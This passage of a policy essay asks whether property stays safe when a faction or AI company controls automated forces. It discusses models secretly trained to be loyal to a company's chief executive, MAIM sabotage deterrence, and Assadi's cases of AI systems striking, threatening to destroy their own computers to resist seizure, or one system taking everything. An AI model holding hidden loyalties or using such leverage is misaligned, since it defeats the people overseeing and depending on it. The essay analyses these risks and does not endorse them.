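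This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell much the same thing. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But AI may speed up AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The leading company's AI might then be so much stronger that no rival's system could defend against it.

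In the hold-up measure, the months needed to replace the leading model and the loss for each month without it would both grow very quickly. A government might not be able to replace the model at all. A copy on its own machines would help less than it helped the Pentagon, because a copy that fell 30 months behind in a quarter would be useless against the company's newest model.

The company could also gain power over the government without threatening to withdraw its model. If it had trained the model to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be in the hands of foreign double agents. The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. Hegseth's department raised a milder version of the first concern in court, saying that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political judgments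 into a model before delivery. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to. But owning a copy of a model wouldn't protect the government from hidden loyalties, because the copy would have them too.

The events of 2026 suggest that the government still has more power than AI companies. It cut off every customer's access to Anthropic's two newest models with one letter, and it replaced Claude on its classified systems over the company's objections. AI companies also depend on suppliers. Most rent at least part of their computing from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which could cut them off the same day, although Google owns its data centres and designs its own chips. All AI companies need electricity from the grid, and the government can order the grid to disconnect them.

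This is a strong reply as long as officials act in time. They would have to notice that a company was pulling far ahead, and the company might have told nobody about its best model. By then their own security forces might be using its products to look for threats. Cotra's scenario also depends on progress accelerating very fast. If it sped up only slightly, rivals would stay close enough to sell a substitute, and the leading company would be in much the same position as Anthropic in February.

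One remedy would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and a closer race would leave the companies less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two legal duties. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it, and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Outsiders would have to check that the companies complied.

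Cotra's rule would end a company's exclusive use of its best model by requiring the company to sell it, so a government could at least defend itself with the same model. But Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it feared what people might do with the model's hacking skills. Under the rule, it would have had to sell Mythos to everyone or stop using it. Most buyers would also use the model through a hosted service, so the company could still cut off their access when they needed it most.

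The duty to train models to obey the law would restrain an ambitious company executive more than a faction in government. A model that refused to seize farms for its maker might seize them for a minister if a statute authorized it, and a faction that controlled the legislature could pass that statute first.

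## Dependence created by foreign rivals

A faction that passes its own laws and owns its own machines still can't legislate for other countries. A foreign state might defeat it in a war, take in the people it robs, arm its opponents or stop trading with it. Any of these dangers could give the faction a reason to leave some property alone.

### An economy strong enough to keep up

In the 1870s Japan's rulers feared that Western powers would dominate their country as they had begun to dominate China, and they needed money for a modern army. They gave farmers firmer legal title to their land by issuing certificates of ownership, and they replaced the old levies on the harvest with a cash tax of 3 percent of the land's value. In the same decade they introduced conscription and stopped sharing rents with the samurai, the old warrior class, by ending their hereditary stipends. Some samurai rebelled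 in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them.

Stalin drew the opposite conclusion from a similar fear. In 1931 he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up before they crushed it. At the time, he was taking peasants' land, partly to pay for factories.

A ruler's incentive to protect property depends heavily on how soon he expects to fight. Suppose he collects 100 a year in taxes while property is secure. A general seizure would bring in 150 at once, but people would then produce less and taxes would fall to 40 a year. His total revenue would be higher for the first two and a half years and lower after that. A ruler with a distant rival therefore has more reason to protect owners than one with enemy tanks already at the border.

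Foreign rivalry benefits only the owners whose work the war effort needs, such as farmers and machine-tool makers. A widow's spare flat adds nothing to the country's strength, so the faction could take it without falling behind its rivals.

### Owners and skilled people who leave

If the threat of leaving is all that restrains a faction, the most it can take from an owner is

value of staying − (value of leaving − cost of moving)

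In the table, staying is worth 100 to each owner over ten years. The other numbers are invented.

| What the owner has | Value abroad | Cost of moving | Most the faction can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 98 | 1 | 3 |
| A programmer's skills | 110 | 40 | 30 |
| A factory | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| A farm | Can't move | – | 100 |

Shares are among the easiest things to seize, though they look safest here, because a government can freeze them through a broker's database. Their owner has to move them before the government acts. The programmer has more time to leave, but the faction can keep her by giving her a personal exemption and the farmer nothing, as Russia did with its draft waivers.

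Leaving also requires an open border. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and departures rose after the government forced the remaining private farmers into collectives in 1960. The government built the Berlin Wall instead of returning the farms. Hundreds of the guards then escaped across the border themselves, which machines guarding it would not do.

### Creditors and trading partners

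From 2000, Zimbabwe's government took over thousands of farms, mostly from white farmers. A few of the owners were Dutch, and the Netherlands had an investment treaty with Zimbabwe. In 2009 an international tribunal awarded a group of the Dutch owners more than €8 million, which they tried to collect through an American court. Zimbabwean farmers had won a similar case before a southern African regional tribunal in 2008. The government ignored that ruling, and the region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010.

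The treaty gave foreign owners a claim that most citizens lacked, and even those owners had trouble getting paid. Outside pressure would protect citizens only if trading partners cared enough about seizures from people who aren't their own nationals to give up some trade. They would also have to offer to resume that trade if the faction returned the property.

Creditors care more narrowly about repayment. In the 1980s Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, paid off almost all the country's foreign debt by exporting food and fuel while Romanians queued for bread and lived in unheated flats. A faction could likewise keep an excellent credit record by robbing its residents.

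Sanctions can make property less safe. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, in response to the invasion of Ukraine. In 2023 Russia took control of Danone's and Carlsberg's local businesses. A government whose reserves are already frozen has less to fear from a further penalty, and it may want something to bargain with.

### Rivals that arm or shelter opponents

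William of Orange landed in England in 1688 with about 15,000 soldiers, after seven prominent Englishmen invited him. The Dutch wanted England as an ally against France, and English landowners got a stronger Parliament. The foreign army helped secure property, but mainly for the people the Dutch needed as partners.

A rival can now strike deep inside a country without landing an army. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from the front, with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. A foreign state could smuggle drones to dispossessed farmers in the same way. Without having to persuade any soldier to defect, the farmers could then attack the depots where police robots recharge. But they would need a sponsor that wanted them to win, and it might demand a naval base or a mine in return.

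Foreign support for a ruler's opponents also gives him a reason to treat owners as enemy agents. The United States removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from its West Coast in 1942. Most were American citizens, and many had to sell farms and shops within days for a fraction of their value. The Supreme Court upheld the removal even though America's courts were independent.

### What AI would change

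Japan's government needed farmers' taxes, and all the economic restraints similarly depend on residents producing something the faction can't easily get elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, so that a state could in effect turn capital into labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI systems' total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, and argues that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

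If residents produce 80 percent of a country's output and a seizure makes them produce half as much, the faction loses 40 percent of output. If they produce only 5 percent, it loses 2.5 percent. In the second case, it could rob them without falling far behind its rivals, and it would have little reason to mind if they left.

The machines that replaced them would be easy to keep in the country. A company could copy a model abroad in hours and might get some chips out, though police could stop the lorries at the gate. It couldn't take the building, the cooling or the grid connection. As more of a country's income came from data centres, more of it would come from property that, like the farm in the table, can't be moved.

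A faction might also get so far ahead that no rival could threaten it. To prevent this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would also leave people and capital several places to go.

But rivalry between states protects owners only if the states compete for something those owners have. Ten governments that all need programmers will compete for one who leaves her country, perhaps by offering her secure title to a house. If machines have replaced programmers in all ten countries, none has much reason to admit her. Her savings would be no safer abroad, because a foreign faction could freeze her account as easily as the one she had fled.

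### Rivals that threaten sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, describe a way for states to stop one another from getting too far ahead. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower everyone else, they argue, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects sabotage, none should make the attempt. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

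Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his colleagues see a particular warning sign in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such a project would be easy to damage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and powerful states could block its chip supply for months or years.

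The main objection is that a rival might not dare to carry out the threat, or know when to. AI improves gradually, so a rival may never see a moment at which it has to act, as it would with a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere. The owner could also deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the American government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

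AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how little a rival may be able to see. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and credited better algorithms for much of its success. The model surprised senior American officials, who could not have foreseen it by counting Chinese data centres. A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a data centre that turned out to be running ordinary cloud services.

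Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics have taken the nuclear comparison too literally. MAIM only requires a state to interrupt a rival's project before it is finished, not to survive an attack and retaliate. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which leaves time to act. Vague threats can also work. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, and nobody seems willing to test it. This answers part of the objection, but the saboteur still has to accept the other side's response. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that no one would go far enough to stop it.

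*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast with nuclear weapons into a formula. A state will launch a nuclear first strike only if the prize is worth at least

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of striking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. With I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.5, the prize must be worth 1,020. If the enemy hides its missiles better and π falls to 0.1, it must be worth 9,100. In the paper's model of a race to build human-level AI, D drops out of the formula. A state that holds back doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may go ahead anyway, so even an enormous expected disaster slows neither of them.

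*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. It also models two states that each choose to race or pause, but finds cost thresholds beyond which pausing is in a state's own interest. The two models differ on whether a state can reduce its own danger by stopping. Credible sabotage would help make pausing worthwhile, since a state that raced would suffer a loss it couldn't avoid by moving first.

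The surveillance that makes a faction secure at home could undermine this kind of deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring may make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) favors making America's AI industry more resilient, whereas MAIM depends on keeping projects vulnerable.

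Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would do little for a farmer facing eviction, because rivals would attack only projects that threatened them, and a few thousand police robots in another country's capital would not. Owners would benefit indirectly. By preventing any state from dominating the rest, MAIM would leave other countries for people to flee to and for the faction to worry about. A ban on fully automated AI research would also force the faction to keep some human researchers, who might get good houses and firm contracts as a result.

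### Rivalry as a reason to automate

The same rivals also give a state its best reason to acquire automated forces quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect military competition to push states towards automation, and American policy in 2026 fits that expectation. On 9 January the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race. Pete Hegseth tells commanders in the strategy to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its controllers intend. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.

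That trade-off may make sense against China, but it weakens the checks that would show whom a system really obeys. Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. That demand led to his dispute with Anthropic, and it turned a foreign threat into a reason to remove a supplier's limits on domestic surveillance.

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will buy drones and robots and help units use them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and cited Ukraine's ability to adapt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and for the Pentagon to send President Trump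 its choice of commander by 7 January. The Pentagon is asking Congress for new powers for the command. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

None of this is meant to eliminate soldiers. The January strategy aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and the services are creating careers in robotics, so the command will probably need more skilled people for some years. But these people will be specialists whose skills make it possible to send machines where infantry used to go. Even if a government builds this force only to defend its borders, a later government could use it to police the country's cities.

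States could agree to slow down together, but they have made little progress. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons ratified by 128 countries, any one of which can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to give up, and each can cite the others as its reason for refusing.

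A treaty might slow the development of machines that governments could later use at home. It would probably not restrict that domestic use, because the convention covers armed conflict and, since a 2001 amendment, has expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. A government could sign the treaty and keep its robots out of war, but still use them to clear a village in its own country.

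## Whether the remaining dependence protects property in general or only insiders

Suppose the faction that clears the village still needs 500 engineers and five suppliers. It could pay each engineer an extra $1 million a year and promise never to touch her house. It could give each supplier a contract with an extra $200 million a year in profit. These privileges would cost $1.5 billion a year, and the villagers would get nothing. If the faction could take $10 billion a year from everyone else, respecting their property would cost it far more than the privileges do.

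A faction's dependence on others protects people in general only if a general rule is the easiest way to satisfy those it depends on. That usually requires too many supporters to deal with one at a time.

### Private goods for a few supporters, public goods for many

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), centres on the number of supporters who keep a ruler in power. *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, a shorter account by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), calls these supporters the winning coalition and defines the selectorate as everyone who has some chance of joining it. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it included almost every citizen, though the winning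 coalition was small.

A ruler can reward his coalition with private goods, which only its members receive, or with public goods, which everyone receives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues count property rights and the rule of law as public goods, and personal protection from the law as a private one. Private goods cost more as the coalition grows, because the ruler has to pay for each recipient, while a court system costs about the same whether he has 500 supporters or 5 million.

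The formulas in Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, a 2026 version of the theory, show how a ruler would switch from one to the other. He provides an amount g of public goods at a price p, and gives an amount z of private goods to each of W supporters, so he spends

pg + Wz

In their example, a supporter values this package at √g + √z, so the first unit of either good is worth more to her than later ones. Write a for √g and b for √z. The ruler wants to spend as little as possible on pa² + Wb² while keeping a + b at the level that satisfies his supporters. He does so when pa = Wb, and the share of his spending that goes on public goods is then

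W / (W + p)

In the table, p is 10,000, so a unit of public goods costs as much as giving one unit of private goods to each of 10,000 people. Each supporter needs a package worth 1.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Share spent on public goods | Public goods everyone receives | Private goods each supporter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 5% | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

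People outside the coalition get more than 400 times as much when the ruler needs a million supporters as when he needs 505. His motives are the same in both cases, but he can't afford to make private bargains with a million people.

The larger the selectorate, the less each supporter can demand. Suppose a challenger would need 500 engineers. If only 1,000 people could do the work, an engineer who helped him would have an even chance of a place in his coalition. If 50,000 people could do it, her chance would be 1 percent, so she would settle for much less from the present ruler. AI that can do engineers' work would therefore let the ruler pay them less to stay loyal. In the theory, members of a small coalition want the selectorate to be small too, so engineers might ask for a licence that few people can get, which would not help the villagers.

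### Why even many supporters may not be enough

General property rights would be harder to obtain than the table suggests. A court can hear some people's cases and turn others away, so property rights are only partly a public good. A faction with 10,000 supporters might set up excellent courts for those supporters alone, much as Venice's ruling families did for themselves.

The price of general rights, p, also includes what the faction gives up by not robbing people. The faction gave up little when seizing property took thousands of reluctant police. If machines make seizure cheap and this raises p from 10,000 to 100,000, a ruler with 10,000 supporters cuts the share he spends on public goods from 50 percent to 9 percent. Automation could thus weaken general rights even if the number of supporters stays the same.

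The faction also doesn't have to satisfy everyone whose work it uses. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe Indian constituencies where a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to please the patron and could neglect the voters. A chip maker may have 80,000 employees, but the faction needs to please only the few people who could stop deliveries.

AI would also make separate deals easier to manage. A ruler with a million favoured subjects once needed many clerks to track what each had been promised. AI agents could keep those records and adjust each person's benefits every month. The benefits would still be expensive, but the ruler would have one less reason to replace separate deals with a general rule.

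Rulers in Melnick and colleagues' model provide somewhat more public goods than the table implies, because people who benefit from these goods are less likely to rebel. The ruler's coalition of supporters bears the burden of putting down a revolt. If machines removed that burden, the extra public goods would disappear, at least where supporters would rather replace the leader than let a revolution win.

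### Whether the evidence supports the theory

The 2003 book reported that countries with larger winning coalitions did better on many measures, even after allowing for how democratic they were. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the statistics. Coalition size and democracy correlate at about 0.8, so a test has to separate their effects. The book's method included only the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict, so whatever the two had in common counted as an effect of coalition size, exactly as if the book had left democracy out.

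Clarke and Stone corrected this and reran the tests. Of 70 results, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The book had linked the largest coalitions to nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, a figure more than four times too large. Larger coalitions had seemed to go with higher government spending, but after the correction they went with lower spending.

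Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. In their new tests, coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Both sides had to use a crude measure that sorted countries' coalitions into five sizes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a finer measure, which generally explained policy better than eight standard measures of regime type.

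Using data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, Melnick and colleagues find that a large increase in coalition size is associated with a rise in public goods of about two-fifths of a standard deviation, and that public goods decline slightly the longer a leader stays in office. They attribute the decline to leaders gradually replacing supporters they distrust. Those who remain expect to keep their places, so a leader can reward them less and the public less still. If this is right, a faction's early generosity is a poor predictor of how it will behave later.

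The theory's creators helped produce all of these supportive tests. Their main measure of public goods is also a rating of how fairly public services reach different political groups, which is weak evidence of whether the state will take someone's farm. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the theory is too imprecise for studying dictatorships, where often no formal procedure determines who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition. A controlling faction would probably lack such a procedure too. The theory gives a good reason to expect a small group of supporters to get privileges, but it can't be used to predict how many supporters a faction would need before general rights became cheaper than privileges.

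### A ruler who lives on taxes

A ruler might protect property even if he had no supporters to satisfy. The "stationary bandit" in Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) does so because he takes a share of the whole country's output and therefore gains when it grows. Olson calls this an encompassing interest.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, compare such a ruler with a democratic majority that also earns its own living. Suppose a country produces 100 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers output by 1. A ruler who lives only on taxes sets the rate at 50 percent. A majority that earns a quarter of all income and keeps the tax revenue sets it at 33 percent, because the tax also reduces its own earnings. A majority that earns half of all income sets it at zero.

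A faction that owned half the economy would have that majority's power to take property but would lack its reason to stop. The faction's income would come from machines, which don't produce less when it robs a shopkeeper.

How long a ruler expects to last also matters. Olson points out that a ruler with little time left gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes he would collect from it before his rule ends. Ignoring interest, a field worth 100 that yields 4 a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to last more than 25 years.

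The best reason to think that automated enforcement could make property safer is that soldiers can overthrow a ruler at any time, which gives him a reason to take what he can now. A faction that nobody could overthrow could wait 40 years and collect 160 from the field.

But AI might change the field's value or the tax it brings in. If the field would be worth 300 as a site for a data centre, the ruler would leave it alone only if he expected 75 more years in power. If machines undercut the farmer and his tax fell to 1 a year, the ruler would have to expect another century in power to spare even a field worth 100. The faction's patience helps owners only while their work still brings in enough tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, similarly argue that a ruler's sources of revenue affect whether he responds to the threat of revolution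 with more public goods or fewer freedoms.

### Owners who fear that they may be next

Even a ruler who wants a large tax base can rob one merchant, as long as the robbery doesn't scare the others. Whether it would scare them is central to *The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize about how to stop advanced AI systems from robbing and killing people. Assadi wants to give these systems property of their own, so that they have a stake in keeping property secure.

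His main example involves no AI. The other 49 American states could take Alaska's private and state property, worth roughly $1 trillion, because they have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't partly out of sympathy for Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property would be taken next. People who expect to lose a business stop investing in it, so even those who kept their property would find less to buy.

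In Russia, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, banned private trade and took peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. There was also a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole decline. But Lenin soon allowed private trade again, so he evidently thought confiscation accounted for enough of the decline to justify the change.

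The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that owners could distinguish between people who produce something and people who don't. If machines do all the useful work, robbing the unproductive wouldn't frighten anyone whose work matters. Assadi replies that today's productive systems will become obsolete too, and that if they establish that the strong may rob the useless, they will eventually be robbed themselves. Weaker systems that still do some of the work might also strike or demand higher pay once they saw what had happened to people.

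The reply about obsolescence applies at least as well to a faction's engineers. An engineer who expects AI to replace her in five years can demand a generous pension now, but once it does, she will have nothing left to withhold and the faction can stop paying. So she has a reason to insist, while she still can, on courts that protect people who are no longer useful. This is one of the few ways insiders' self-interest could lead to rights for outsiders. But she might be satisfied with a rule that covered only retired engineers, as the mamluk commanders were satisfied with endowments that covered their own children.

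Assadi also says his argument would fail if a single AI system surpassed everyone else, because it would have nobody to frighten and could take everything. He thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance of the kind of runaway software improvement that might produce such a system at 5–10 percent. But a human faction could be in much the same position without any runaway improvement if it controlled the armed machines and had enough income of its own to do without other people's investment.

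People may also feel safe while the government robs somebody else. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other nations and drove them off their land. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake because it gave other Native American nations less reason to trust American offers. Yet white landowners didn't conclude that their own farms were in danger, and many acquired Cherokee land. A seizure may not frighten owners who can see a clear line between themselves and the victims and trust the government to respect it. Automated enforcement could make such lines easier to follow, since the government could seize the accounts on its list and no others.

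### An agreement among the wealthy

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Philip Trammell and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI discuss how people could live if AI and robots did nearly all the work. One common proposal is a basic income paid by the state to everyone. Critics worry that the state might stop paying once it no longer needed people's labour. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour it does not value highly, such as the elderly, the disabled and the destitute.

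They explain how this can last. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect act against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each citizen keeps paying because the rest would treat him the same way. The same arrangement could protect small owners who have no power of their own.

Suppose that five people own all the robots, and that each gains 3 a year from dealing with each of the other four. One of them could seize small owners' property worth 10. If the other four then refused to deal with him for a year, he would lose 12, so he leaves the property alone. But if all five agree to seize it and share it out, nobody is left to punish them, and the small owners have no influence over whether the five agree.

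Trammell and Ho also see this weakness. They say people understandably want more than a "carefully constructed game among the wealthy", which a shock or a new bargain among the players could upset. If only one faction were in control, the arrangement couldn't begin, because no other player could punish that faction.

Welfare payments are also weaker evidence than they appear. Older people vote, and most younger voters expect to be old one day, so pensioners have political power. Disabled and destitute people are a better example because they receive support despite having much less influence. But their support comes from governments that depend on voters, taxpayers and officials, and no country has yet tested what happens when its government stops needing these groups. A legislature can also cut a benefit next year, so income from the state is less secure than a house the state can't take.

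### What people believe about who owns what

David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that every government rests on opinion. He reasoned that the governed are always stronger than their rulers because they outnumber them, and that a few people can therefore rule only if the rest believe they should obey. He thought opinion mattered even to a tyrant who ruled through soldiers. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he must have "led his mamalukes, or praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion".

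The opinions that Hume says government rests on include the belief that people have a right to their property. A clerk registers the sale of a house because she thinks the seller owned it and expects the bank and the judge to think so too. Myerson's two peasants accept the ruler's word about their field for the same reason. Nobody has to send soldiers as long as these expectations agree.

A faction with automated forces wouldn't need to persuade its guards, but it would still depend on the opinions of anyone who could countermand its orders, change the machines' software or cut off their power. If ten people shared control, each would have to believe that the other nine would go along with a seizure. Hume's argument that rulers depend on opinion would still apply to those ten, but this dependence would no longer protect anyone else. If the machines obeyed only one person, that person wouldn't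 depend on the other nine either.

The people in control might sincerely believe in property rights, and that could protect owners for a long time, but their successors might not share the belief. Ideas about property have varied widely. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers who made successful hunters give up their kills and occasionally murdered those who wouldn't share. People who grew up living on the output of the faction's machines might see everything they had as the faction's gift.

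Designers could build their own opinions into the machines. A company might train police robots to refuse to carry out any eviction without a court order, and they would still refuse after its current staff had left. But a faction that could retrain the robots could remove this restriction.

### Keeping several suppliers

A country that doubted these restraints could deliberately keep its government partly dependent, for example by making it rely on several independent suppliers for its automated forces. How much this helps depends on whether the suppliers offer the same thing or different things.

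Suppose the government relies on five suppliers, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing to help with a mass seizure of property. If all five sell the same model, the government is blocked only if all of them refuse, which has a 0.2 percent chance. If each provides a different essential part, such as the model, the data centres or the communications, one refusal is enough to block the seizure, and the chance of at least one is 83 percent.

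But a lone supplier of an essential part might become too powerful itself, as Ajeya Cotra fears a leading AI company could. This is a reason to want competing firms. With two firms for each of the five parts, the government is blocked only if both suppliers of any one part refuse. The chance of that is 38 percent, so the country would give up more than half of its protection against the government to get some protection against the suppliers.

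The calculation assumes that the suppliers decide independently. If they all answer to the same government, one threat may make them all comply, and after Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic every American supplier knows what can happen to a company that refuses. A supplier can also trade its veto for a private benefit. It might demand a tax exemption for itself, let the seizure go ahead, and become another insider.

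### Dividing the command

A country could also require several people to approve an order before the machines carry it out. An eviction robot might need electronic signatures from a minister and a judge. This would preserve some of the protection that officers and clerks used to provide by refusing orders. It would also divide the right to give orders without creating rival armies, under which merchants would again need a general's protection.

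Requiring two people doesn't help if both answer to the same superior. Two American officers have to act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch without anyone else's approval. Likewise, a faction could appoint both the judge and the minister, or bribe the judge with a privilege.

A consent requirement would be harder to evade if the signatories were chosen by lot. Suppose that any seizure affecting more than 100 owners needed the consent of 12 citizens, drawn at random that morning from 10 million. The faction couldn't know in advance whom to bribe, so it would need policies that almost everyone could accept. A general rule could then be cheaper than private deals, even though only 12 people had to agree.

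Much would depend on the voting rule. If 70 percent of citizens were willing to let the government rob an unpopular minority, a panel of 12 randomly chosen citizens would approve about 88 percent of the time by majority vote, but only about 1 percent of the time if the vote had to be unanimous. But if 5 percent of citizens objected to every seizure, requiring unanimity would also block nearly half of the lawful ones, such as those against large-scale tax evaders. A faction with good surveillance could also quickly identify the panel's members and threaten them.

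The signature requirement also depends on the software that checks the signatures. Anyone who can update that software without anyone else's approval can remove the requirement, so updates would need the same signatures as evictions. That would slow urgent repairs, and a government facing a foreign attack would have a plausible reason to suspend the rule.

### Machines that their owners can switch off

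Trammell and Ho describe a more radical possibility, in which the state gives every citizen some valuable equipment or buildings, each with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. After robots had taken over the work, owners could strike by shutting down their property, much as workers can strike now by withholding their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous if done badly, but they use it to show how far a country could go in giving people direct control of capital.

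A remote off switch makes a stolen machine less valuable, as the lock did with the combine harvesters taken from Melitopol. Suppose a machine is worth 100 when it runs and 20 as spare parts, and seizing it costs 30. A faction that seizes it gains 70 if it has no switch and loses 10 if it has one.

Switches could also protect property that has no switch, such as a house, if enough switch owners went on strike to defend it. Ten million owners would be too many for a faction to buy off with special favours, so this proposal relies on the kind of large coalition that selectorate theory associates with general rights. One owner could hardly hurt the faction by shutting down her share, but if a fifth of the owners shut down theirs, a fifth of the capital would stop. Each would lose her income during the strike, so she would have to care enough about a stranger's house to accept that loss.

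People who could buy such control might buy too little of it, because much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects everyone from an oppressive state. The risk that people would buy too little is one reason the state might provide the switches instead of handing out cash. The state might also have to stop people from selling them, or a few buyers could end up with most of the country's switches.

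A foreign enemy who broke into the system could shut down the power grid, and a small group of owners could hold a hospital to ransom. A faction could also defeat the switches by arresting owners before they acted, blocking the signal or building new machines without switches. In the AXRP interview, Assadi suggests that weaker AI systems could similarly deter a seizure by threatening to destroy the computers they run on. Filan objects that as computers become more valuable, their controllers will spend more on making them hard to break.

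A country would also have to install the switches early. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways of sharing control over machines, but they warn that the number that are politically possible may begin to shrink. Today a legislature could require switches, random panels or separate suppliers against the wishes of the people who command the police. Once those people had machines that obeyed only them, the legislature would need their consent.
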